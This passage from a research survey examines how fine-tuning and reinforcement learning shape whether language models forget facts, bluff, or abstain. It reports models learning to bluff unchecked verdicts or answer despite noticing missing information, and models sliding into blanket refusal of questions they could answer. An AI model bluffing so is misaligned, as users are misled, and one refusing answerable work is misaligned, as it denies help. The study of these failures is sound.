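Here η is the learning rate, and ū is the average of the answer lists, weighted by the model's current probabilities for Bergadena. The bracket is large for Greece, so the step raises Greece's score. The last factor, the overlap between the two keys, determines how much of the change carries over to Milan's scores. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when another country's score overtakes Italy's.

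One new fact will rarely do this, but thousands may. Their effects on Milan vary in direction and add up like the steps of a random walk, so the total has a typical size proportional to η√(S/d), where S is the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan's key and all the new keys. A stored fact is at greater risk if S is large or if its answer led the alternatives by only a small margin. This fits the finding that accuracy fell by about 21 points on MaybeKnown facts, compared with 13 on HighlyKnown facts measured from the same starting point.

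The formula puts the table's rows in the right order, but it does not work if the overlaps are the raw similarities shown there. A million codes with an average similarity of 0.45 would make S at least 200,000, while 10,000 names could make it at most 10,000. Yet the loss was about 4 points with the codes and 10.3 with the names. The overlap that matters presumably excludes features that all names share. Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative and use it only to predict orderings. Their derivation also assumes that the new facts all have different answers, but 10,000 places spread over the world's countries must share some answers.

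Removing unknown facts from the training data did not protect everything the model knew. The model initially got about 15% to 17% of WeaklyKnown facts right. Its accuracy on them was about 14% after training on a mix that included unknown facts, but only 4% or 5% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on well-known facts makes weakly known ones harder to retrieve.

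### Preventing the forgetting

If interference causes the errors, it should be possible to block it and keep the rest of the training. Kaplan and colleagues tried *self-distillation*, in which a frozen copy of the model serves as its teacher. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy, and then trained on the full mixture with the loss

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × divergence from the teacher

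The second term, with λ set to 1, penalises the model for moving its next-word probabilities away from the teacher's. They also tried freezing some layers, so that training changed only the others. All the results below are for Qwen 2.5-1.5B.

| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
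| Only feed-forward layers updated | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Only attention layers updated | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary, with known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation let the model learn almost all the new facts and forget few of the old ones. Four alternatives that penalised changes to the weights themselves worked much less well, and the best of them kept accuracy on the held-out facts at 83.4%. In the experiment with invented places, preserving the teacher's probabilities for its 76 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) was enough, while preserving them for 76 random tokens had no effect. This agrees with the associative-memory account, in which the danger comes from plausible competitors such as Greece.

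Updating only the attention layers prevented forgetting because the models learned almost no new facts. In the two larger models, Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training further, to a single part of the attention layers.

They also tested both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-tuning dataset. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the highest value in any of the runs, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test questions. Forgetting in everyday instruction tuning may therefore be much milder than in an experiment where half the examples are unknown to the model.

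### Have the models forgotten, or learned to guess?

The two explanations predict different errors on questions that a model once answered correctly. If new facts interfere with old ones, errors should concentrate on subjects that resemble the new ones. If fine-tuning teaches a habit of answering without grounds, the names of the new subjects should not matter. The model had no grounds for placing Loc_fcfb46ee in any country, so by Schulman's argument, training on codes like this should have taught it to make things up, but it did almost no damage to what the model already knew.

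That is not quite conclusive, because the guessing habit could also spread mainly to similar questions. A model might learn to guess about codes and still recall facts about Milan. The attention-only result is harder to reconcile with the conjecture. Goldberg expected harm when a model generalises from answers it has not memorised. Qwen 2.5-1.5B was trained repeatedly on the same 8,000 unknown answers and memorised about 1% of them, which left general guessing as the main way to lower its loss on the rest. It still answered 93% of the held-out questions correctly, so any guessing habit it learned had not displaced what it knew.

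Either learned guessing or interference could explain why errors spread to other kinds of question, though Gekhman and colleagues took the spread as a sign of learned guessing. If interference were the cause, the damage should be smaller where the subjects are less alike, and the coefficient for unknown facts did shrink, from −8.3 to −3.0. But the benefit from known facts shrank in a similar proportion, from 7.3 to 3.2, so fine-tuning of any kind may have less effect on questions unlike those in the training set.

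Interference is therefore the better-supported explanation for lost knowledge. Schulman and Goldberg were mainly concerned with a different problem, questions that the model could never answer. Their argument predicts that a model fine-tuned on unknown facts will abstain less often when asked about people it knows nothing about, or state its guesses more confidently. Interference alone gives no reason to expect either, though it could change which guess the model makes. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), for example, describes an earlier finding that newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

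A direct test would take a model that sometimes abstains, fine-tune it on unknown facts about either name-like places or codes, and ask it about real people it does not know. It would measure how often the model abstained and how confident it was when it answered. Neither Gekhman and colleagues nor Kaplan and colleagues ran such a test, and the later study's definition of hallucination excludes questions the model never got right.

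The relabelling experiment comes closest. Its model abstained on over 40% of the test questions, so the targets attached to unknown facts affect whether a model answers. But replacing "Hubbard County" with "I don't know" also removes a new fact that could interfere with old ones, so the experiment cannot show which change kept accuracy from falling with further training. Kang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that models respond to new unfamiliar questions in the way they learned to respond to unfamiliar training examples.

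The choice of remedy depends on which explanation is right. Knowledge-aligned fine-tuning, the subject of *Stick to What You Know* (2026), matches the targets to what the model already knows and should help under either explanation. Self-distillation addresses only the forgetting. Its teacher was trained on answering questions but not on declining them, so a model that stays close to that teacher will probably still give a date when asked for a stranger's birthday.

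## What decides whether a model bluffs or admits ignorance?

A model that has no way of knowing an answer can still learn what kind of answer to give. Kang and colleagues propose that it learns a "blind guess". When fine-tuning covers a familiar question, the model can build on associations from pretraining and learn that question's own answer. An unfamiliar question offers few such associations. The model can lower its loss sooner by learning a single response, or mixture of responses, that does as well as possible across all the unfamiliar questions at once:

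blind guess = the distribution of responses P that minimises Σ loss(P, targetᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar training examples i

P, the model's blind guess, is the same for every question. In supervised fine-tuning, it is the mix of target answers that the trainers attached to unfamiliar questions. In reinforcement learning, it is whichever response earns the highest average reward on those questions. The hypothesis is that a model falls back on its blind guess as new questions become less familiar. Schulman and Goldberg feared this habit, but it would help the trainers if the blind guess were "I don't know".

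### Changing only the unfamiliar examples

To test this, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B several times, changing little besides the targets for unfamiliar questions. The first tests used MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model assigned the right letter a probability below about 70%. One training set had targets spread evenly across A to D, while another had the targets for unfamiliar questions split evenly between B and C.

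Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter. The second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C, even when the right answer was A or D.

The next tests used TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with short written answers. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question, increasingly abstained instead. A third model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but these were assigned to questions at random. It abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so it declined some questions it could have answered and answered some it should have declined.

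The random control shows that the second model had learned when to abstain, not just to abstain more often. So the pretrained model must already have had some signal of what it did not know, and fine-tuning linked abstaining to that signal.

### The same penalty for errors, opposite behaviour

In the reinforcement learning tests, the model could abstain by choosing a fifth option on MMLU or by replying "I don't know" on TriviaQA. Under both reward schemes, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining lost 3 points under one scheme and none under the other. The table applies these rewards to an MMLU question on which the model can only guess at random.

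| Response | Average reward if abstaining costs 3 | Average reward if abstaining costs 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess, right one time in four | −1.75 | −1.75 |
| Abstain | −3 | 0 |

As questions became less familiar, models trained with the first reward increasingly guessed, while models trained with the second increasingly abstained. Both rewards penalised wrong answers equally, so the difference came from how they scored abstaining relative to a wrong answer. The first reward is the binary reward multiplied by five, minus three, so it favours guessing. The second favours abstaining when the chance of being right is below 60%.

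Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had taught the models to abstain 50% of the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA. This helped the experiment by giving the reward plenty of abstentions to act on. Kang and colleagues also note that their hypothesis describes completely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar.

When responses can't be checked automatically, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score them. Reward models also guess when a response is unfamiliar. When the unfamiliar responses in their training data were all true, they gave high scores to unfamiliar falsehoods, so reinforcement learning would reward fabrication.

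Kang and colleagues built a "conservative" reward model by training it on Llama 2's own biographies and plot summaries, which were mostly false when the subject was unfamiliar. They compared it with a standard reward model trained on responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. After reinforcement learning with the conservative model, 64% of the facts in new biographies were true, compared with 53% for the standard one. For plot summaries, the figures were 80% and 54%. Asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, a model with supervised fine-tuning alone invented a yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward correctly mentioned puppets and added only that the show was a series of short films.

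### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get much of their training from RLVR on problems that all have an answer, so abstaining never earns a reward. Song and colleagues measured the resulting drop in refusals, which they call the "hallucination tax". They trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, and every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or less after training. Refusals also fell on factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, although the training data was entirely mathematical.

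They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 9% | 99% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 90% | 85% |
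| Accuracy on MATH-500 (harder problems) | 72% | 72% |
| Accuracy on 2023 AMC competition problems | 57% | 50% |

The remedy had uneven results. A model with 1.5 billion parameters still declined to answer only 4% of the unanswerable word problems, and it abstained reliably only with a mix containing 30% unanswerable problems. When unanswerable problems made up 50% of the mix, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from 36% to 25%.

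The blind-guess hypothesis suggests why a small share of unanswerable problems can have such a large effect. In every 100 training problems, 10 are unanswerable. Suppose the model can solve half of the other 90, leaving 45 that are too hard. If it can't tell these 45 from the 10 unanswerable ones, "I don't know" earns the point on 10 of the 55. Guessing would do better only if it were right on more than 22% of the hard problems, which is unlikely in competition mathematics, so the model does best by abstaining on all 55.

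That would barely show up in the results, because Song and colleagues report accuracy on answerable problems, and abstaining on a problem the model would have got wrong does not lower accuracy. They also did not test answerable factual questions, so the 99% refusal rate could reflect either good judgement about what nobody knows or a general reluctance to answer factual questions.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how reasoning training affects abstention on a wider range of questions. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. One is a request for a dog's prednisone dose, prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram, that omits the dog's weight. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary chat models they were made from. When they should have abstained, the reasoning models did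 so 24% less often on average, even in mathematics and science. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and worsened on another.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of rewards, because both reasoning models learned by imitating other models' worked solutions and may have copied the habit of always reaching an answer. Tülu 3 allows a better test because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and the next stage, which trained the model on preferences between pairs of responses, but then declined during RLVR. On questions with missing context, abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the data contained few such questions.

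Newer models show a similar pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and chat versions from six model families. The chat versions were better at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at solving answerable ones, while the reasoning versions were better at solving. All the reasoning models abstained less accurately than the people in a small comparison study, even though the models' prompt warned that information might be missing.

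### Predicting when a reward will teach bluffing

In some tasks, a check can confirm one kind of answer but not the other. For example, a test can prove that a program has a bug, but passing tests do not prove that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) asks when a reward based on such a check teaches a model to bluff.

In one task, the model judges whether a Python function is correct. For example, a function meant to return the *n*th term of an arithmetic progression, *a* + (*n* − 1)*d*, might instead calculate *a* + (*n* − 2)*d*. The model can answer "buggy" and supply an input that exposes the fault, such as *a* = 1, *n* = 5 and *d* = 2, where the function returns 7 instead of 9. This earns a reward r if the input works and 0 if it doesn't. Or the model can answer "correct", which earns a reward b, smaller or larger than r. Nothing checks this answer, so the model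 earns b even when it is bluffing about a faulty function.

Let p be the model's chance of finding a working input when it tries. An honest attempt then earns pr on average. Suppose that, of n responses to a faulty program, k are bluffs. If GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, the expected advantages are

bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)
honest attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

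The fractions affect the size of the push but not its direction. Every mixed group favours honest attempts if pr/b is above 1 and favours bluffs if it is below 1. Trainers can measure p before reinforcement learning starts, so they could check this prediction in advance.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested it in seven conditions with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Four conditions used logic puzzles in which the model had to prove that a statement follows from given rules or show that it doesn't. "Extra training" in the table means a preliminary round that rewarded only valid proofs and refutations, which raised p. A run counted as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible, and as surviving if it did so in at least 60%.

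| Task | p before training | Highest pr/b at which all runs collapsed | Lowest pr/b above it at which all survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, after extra training | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
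| Abstention on GSM8K | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, but the brackets are wide for code, and most of their ends come from a single run. The prediction also assumes no group normalisation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that the usual division by the standard deviation would move the threshold for the two-step puzzles to about 0.77, but they did not train a model that way.

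### Avoidable and unavoidable failure

Honesty survived in some runs slightly below the threshold because p rose during training. Honest attempts became rarer, since bluffing earned more reward, but the remaining ones succeeded more often. Honesty recovered if pr/b passed 1 before the attempts died out, which is the "race" in the title.

To test the explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The expected reward was the same at the start, but better attempts no longer raised it. With two-step puzzles and pr/b at 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered in all four models trained with the real check, ending at 68–85%. In all four trained with the lottery, it ended at 1% or less. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, honesty survived in five of the runs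 with the real check and in none with the lottery.

The lottery makes failure unavoidable because improving an attempt cannot change its chance of being rewarded. So a model that fails through lack of skill may improve enough to stay honest, but one that fails just as often through bad luck learns to bluff if bluffing earns slightly more reward. Above the threshold, honesty did not collapse even with the lottery. At pr/b of 1.07, a model trained with it ended 87% honest, although it randomly lost the reward on about a quarter of its honest attempts.

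The simple threshold leaves out the programs that really are correct. Training rewards "correct" on those, and some of this push carries over to faulty programs. Bottman and Oblomkov's fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

where p̃ is the success rate on the cases where the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the pull from cases where the unchecked verdict is right. The pull is strong at first and fades as the model settles those cases. At pr/b of 1.25, Qwen2.5-Coder's detection of faulty programs therefore fell from 66% to zero before climbing back to 39% by the end of training. When the researchers removed the correct programs from training, detection rose to 92% within ten steps, but the model soon called every correct program faulty.

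Setting the reward for honest verdicts too high had a similar side effect. At pr/b of 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74% before training. To address low ratios, the researchers start with a high reward for verified answers and cut it once the model has improved. On the three-step puzzles, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest, while an identically tested model trained without the high-reward phase fell to 4–15% at the same reduced reward.

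### Why a model kept answering above the critical penalty

The GSM8K condition used the error-penalised reward, which gives the guaranteed payoff to "I don't know" instead of a bluff. Adding λ to every reward leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged and puts the reward in the same form as the code task's, with b = λ and r = 1 + λ. The requirement that pr/b > 1 then becomes the abstention threshold again, and the model should keep answering if λ is below p/(1 − p).

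Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got 70.1% of its answers right before training, which puts the critical penalty at 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. Bottman and Oblomkov trained it for 100 steps at penalties above and below that value.

| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Held-out problems answered after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 97–99% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 97% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 94% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 1% or less |

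At a penalty of 2.93, the model should have stopped answering, but within 40 steps its accuracy on the problems it answered had risen above the 75% it needed. Most of this gain probably came from better arithmetic and reasoning rather than from skipping hard problems, because accuracy rose by a similar amount at the lowest penalty, where the model skipped almost nothing. At 9.38, accuracy reached only 77–80% before the model stopped answering.

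This escape was possible because the errors were avoidable. Practice doesn't raise the success rate on questions about strangers' birthdays, so the same penalty would push the model steadily towards abstaining, which is the right result in that case.

Chow's rule would require the model to abstain according to a problem's difficulty, but the penalty only partly produced this behavior. At a penalty of 2.93, the model abstained on only 11% of the problems it had often failed, compared with 1% of the rest. At 9.38, it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Much of what it learned was a general tendency to answer or abstain that was shared across problems.

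### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

A model may give a false answer because it fails to detect that it lacks the information, or because it detects this and answers anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their working and then gave a definite final answer.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured separately how often models detected missing information and how often they abstained. They used another model to judge detection from the written reasoning. Rewarding abstention with ordinary GRPO raised the share of underspecified questions on which Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking abstained from 21.1% to 63.6%. The trained model detected the problem in 77.8% of cases, so on at least 14% of the questions it detected the problem and answered anyway.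 When the researchers instead trained models to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, the models abstained almost every time they detected missing information.

A model may detect more than it writes in its working. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, even when they fail to abstain. To look for such a signal before and after a model learned to bluff, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the original two-step puzzle model. The classifier learned to distinguish statements that follow from the rules from those that don't, and they then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given one statement of each kind, it still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time, although the models now labelled almost every statement as following.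 The distinction survived training, but the statements that didn't follow had shifted past the classifier's original cut-off.

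## Do penalties for wrong answers teach sound abstention or blanket refusal?

In theory, the error-penalised reward teaches a model to abstain only when its chance of being right falls below λ/(1+λ). In most training runs it reduces wrong answers, but the share of right answers lost with them has ranged from almost none to all, depending on the penalty, the difficulty of the training questions and the algorithm.

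### Runs that kept most of the right answers

Wei, Yang and colleagues (*TruthRL*, 2026) used GRPO to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, while the reward for abstaining varied from run to run. If abstaining earns a points and an answer has probability p of being right, answering has the higher expected reward when p − (1 − p) is greater than a, so the abstention threshold is (1 + a)/2. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could consult retrieved documents.

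| Reward for abstaining | Abstention threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

A reward of −1 for abstaining is the binary reward on a different scale, and it almost eliminated abstention. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, the model kept about two-thirds of that run's accuracy gain and gave half as many wrong answers.

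Comparing neighbouring rows gives a rough check on which answers the model gave up. Moving from 0 to +0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6 points, so about 63% of the abandoned answers were right. A model should drop such answers when its threshold rises from 50% to 75%. In the step from −0.5 to 0, only about 13% of the abandoned answers were right.

The training records help explain this selectivity. During training, the share of abstentions rose in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups with at least one right answer. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with a reward of 0 abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the binary reward gave a false answer almost every time.

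Wei and colleagues also tried to identify unavoidable errors in advance. They sampled 256 responses to each training question. If none was right, they marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge and gave a full point for "I don't know." This did slightly worse than the plain reward, with 21.9% wrong answers instead of 19.4%. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned.

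### Raising the price of an error

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B at each of six values of the penalty λ. The task was a logic puzzle about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Training used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so λ kept its full size.

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. At penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model declined about 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. At a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles by around step 80 of training, but 10% by step 300. At a penalty of 20, it eventually declined every puzzle.

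Mohamadi and colleagues take the recovery at λ = 10 as a sign that the model had kept its skills and was adjusting when to use them. But a trainer who stopped at step 80 would have had a model that refused nearly every puzzle.

On competition mathematics, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 10 for the larger Qwen3.5-4B cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from almost nothing to 34%. Right answers fell from about 89% to 63%, so the model lost about three right answers for every wrong one it avoided. At λ = 10, one wrong answer cancels ten right ones, so the model trained with this penalty scores 0.35 points per problem, while the one trained without a penalty scores −0.25. Whether the extra abstention counts as hedging depends on whether an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good.

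The puzzle model trained at λ = 1 sometimes abstained on puzzles it could solve with more attempts. It first abstained on 19.5% of the test. When the researchers let it retry those puzzles, up to 64 attempts in total, abstention fell to 0.5% and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. About four in five of the extra answers were right.

The same reward can affect two models very differently. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, again with −1 for an error and a varying reward for abstaining. Before training, with no option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen 67.5%.

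| Reward for abstaining | Abstention threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The difference may have a simpler explanation than the larger model's robustness, which is the reason Jha and colleagues give. Granite's abstention jumped when the threshold passed its average accuracy, the point at which answering everything began to score worse than abstaining. Qwen's average accuracy was above all four thresholds. Still, refusing every question was not Granite's best response at the 65% threshold, because in the run with a 50% threshold it had chosen to answer 21% of the questions and got about 71% of those right. But the test had only about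 100 questions, so that result rests on about 15 right answers.

On open-ended mathematics, by contrast, Granite said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before reinforcement learning and never afterwards, because training cannot reward a response that the model almost never produces. When the researchers fine-tuned it on data in which a random 30% of the targets were "I don't know" and then applied the reward, it abstained on 39% of the problems. Right answers fell to 35%, from 46% before any training.

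### The abstention trap

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, traced how the error-penalised reward can push a model into refusing too much. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a question, six of them wrong and two of them abstentions. At λ = 1, each wrong answer gets a reward of −1 and each abstention gets 0, which gives advantages of −0.58 and +1.73 respectively. Any group with this mix pushes the model towards abstaining, and such groups were the most common of those that affected abstention early in training.

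Each push toward abstention is correct for its own question, which the model has just failed six times, but it carries over to other questions. As the model abstains more, its groups contain fewer right answers to push it back toward answering. Once every response is an abstention, the rewards are all equal and the model stops learning. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". With a batch size of 64, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct soon reached 100% abstention and remained there. With larger batches its accuracy also dropped early, but less severely.

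Their remedy makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other responses in the group. A right answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1. Abstaining earns 1 point if no response in the group is right, and otherwise loses 1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use the new reward and half use the binary reward, under which a group with no right answers has no effect on training. In the second stage, all the questions use the new reward. The table gives results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that also supplied the training data.

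| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% / 55.3% / 6.0% | 23.0% / 44.5% / 32.5% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% / 43.7% / 0% | 37.0% / 63.0% / 0% |
| Error-penalised, λ = 1 | 34.9% / 11.5% / 53.6% | 11.9% / 5.1% / 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% / 16.7% / 40.6% | 26.3% / 24.2% / 49.5% |

Gao and colleagues treat the third row as a failure because both models gave fewer right answers. That is debatable for Qwen2.5. At λ = 1, the reward is right answers minus wrong ones, so the model that abstained on 83% of the questions scores 6.8 points, compared with 2.1 for KARL and −26 for the binary reward. Qwen2.5 never got more than 37% of these questions right in any run, so under a 50% threshold it should decline most of them, and 70% of the answers it still gave were right. For Llama, KARL scores 26.0 and the plain penalty 23.4.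 The run that reached 100% abstention is a clearer case of blanket refusal, since it scores 0 when the same model could have earned over 20 points.

KARL also changes which questions a model should answer. If a model gets a question right one time in five, a group of eight attempts will contain at least one right answer 83% of the time, and abstaining is then penalized as much as an error. KARL therefore encourages the model to keep trying questions that it usually gets wrong. This protects right answers, but it also helps explain why KARL left Qwen2.5 with almost five times as many false answers as the plain penalty did.

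The model must still abstain sometimes at the end of the first stage. When the researchers used only the binary reward in that stage, Llama stopped abstaining and never resumed, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

### Why training can slide into total refusal

Reinforcement learning usually guards against drastic changes by subtracting a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the base model. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, prove that this penalty can fail to stop a model that used to answer nearly everything from switching to blanket refusal.

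Let P be the probability that the model answers a question and v its log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). Answering earns m = p − λ(1 − p) on average, where p is again the chance of being right. If β is the strength of the pull and v₀ the base model's log-odds, training changes v in proportion to

P(1 − P) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The first term in the bracket is the push from the reward, and the second is the pull back to the base model. The factor P(1 − P) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so both become about 250 times weaker.

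The reward has less influence once a model rarely answers, because training then includes few examples of the reward for answering. The KL penalty's pull back toward the base model also weakens, because the penalty levels off as the model approaches constant refusal. If the base model answers 88% of the time, a model that always refuses incurs a penalty of β times ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1β. At a typical β of 0.01, that is about 0.02 points, and moving from rare answers to none adds almost nothing to it.

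A model that learned about each question separately would come to no lasting harm, because the shared factor slows learning without changing its direction. Che and colleagues show that such a model approaches Chow's rule as β shrinks. For a collapse, three conditions must hold together:

- Answering every question loses points on average, meaning that average accuracy is below λ/(1+λ).
- The questions share a bounded signal, so that the decision to answer depends on a common baseline plus a limited adjustment for confidence.
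- Abstaining is a response that the model can choose during training.

Their simulation shows how these conditions combine. Half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. At λ = 4.5 the threshold is 82%, so the model should answer only the easy ones. On average, answering earns 0.45 points on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one. The hard questions push the common baseline down more than seven times as strongly as the easy ones push it up, so the probability of answering falls for both. To recover, the model has to give its confidence signal more weight, but by then the factor P(1 − P) has slowed all learning.

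With a strong confidence signal, the best policy in this simulation answers 47% of the questions, but the trained model answered none after 10,000 steps. At λ = 1, average accuracy is 55%, which is above the 50% threshold, so the first condition fails and the model does not collapse into refusing every question.

A trainer could easily miss the problem because the training curve looks like steady progress. Answering every question would earn −1.48 points per question here, while refusing every question scores 0, so the average reward rises towards zero as the model refuses more often.

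### How group normalisation replaces the penalty

Group normalisation adds a separate distortion. Once answers are rare, a group of G responses usually contains at most one, and the rest are abstentions with a reward of 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that lone answer gets an advantage of +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. The size of λ no longer matters. On average, the push towards answering is proportional to

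p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This result is the same as for a penalty of 1, whatever penalty λ the trainers chose. It favors answering once the probability of being right, p, exceeds 0.5, so with λ = 4.5 the threshold falls from 0.82 to 0.50. GRPO then encourages answers with a 60% or 70% chance of being right, which the reward was designed to deter.

When answers to such a question are common, the full penalty applies and pushes the other way. The two effects balance when the model answers roughly once per group, so the group size, not the penalty, determines how often it answers. DAPO's method of discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling new ones does not help. For the same number of sampled responses, the model collapses just as far, and the pull towards the base model is even weaker.

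Che and colleagues checked this on real data by training a small answer-or-abstain gate on top of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Once the gate rarely answered, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 for wrong answers all had the same effect on training.

### Collapse in working models, and a repair

The main experiment trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of short factual questions it usually got right and ones it usually got wrong. The model's first token had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal. The researchers used RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so group normalisation could not have caused a collapse.

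On 500 held-out questions that the model knew well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs, and was below 0.00003 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run that removed the reward's effect only on the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000 throughout. Penalizing errors on questions the model could not answer had therefore made it stop answering questions it knew well.

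A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed into abstention within ten steps. It kept abstaining for about 6,000 steps, then recovered somewhere between steps 6,300 and 7,900. By the end, the median probability of answering was back to 1.0, although the mean was only 0.65. Such a late recovery is possible under the theory, and the smaller model had not recovered when training ended.

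Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every training question, so it keeps receiving feedback, and it reports a confidence with each answer. Training scores that confidence with the Brier rule and adds a reward for correct answers. In deployment, the system hides answers whose confidence is below the threshold. Trained this way on the same questions, the smaller model's coverage, the share of questions it would answer in deployment, rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. In both cases a simple classifier read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so the experiment did not test confidence that a model states in words.

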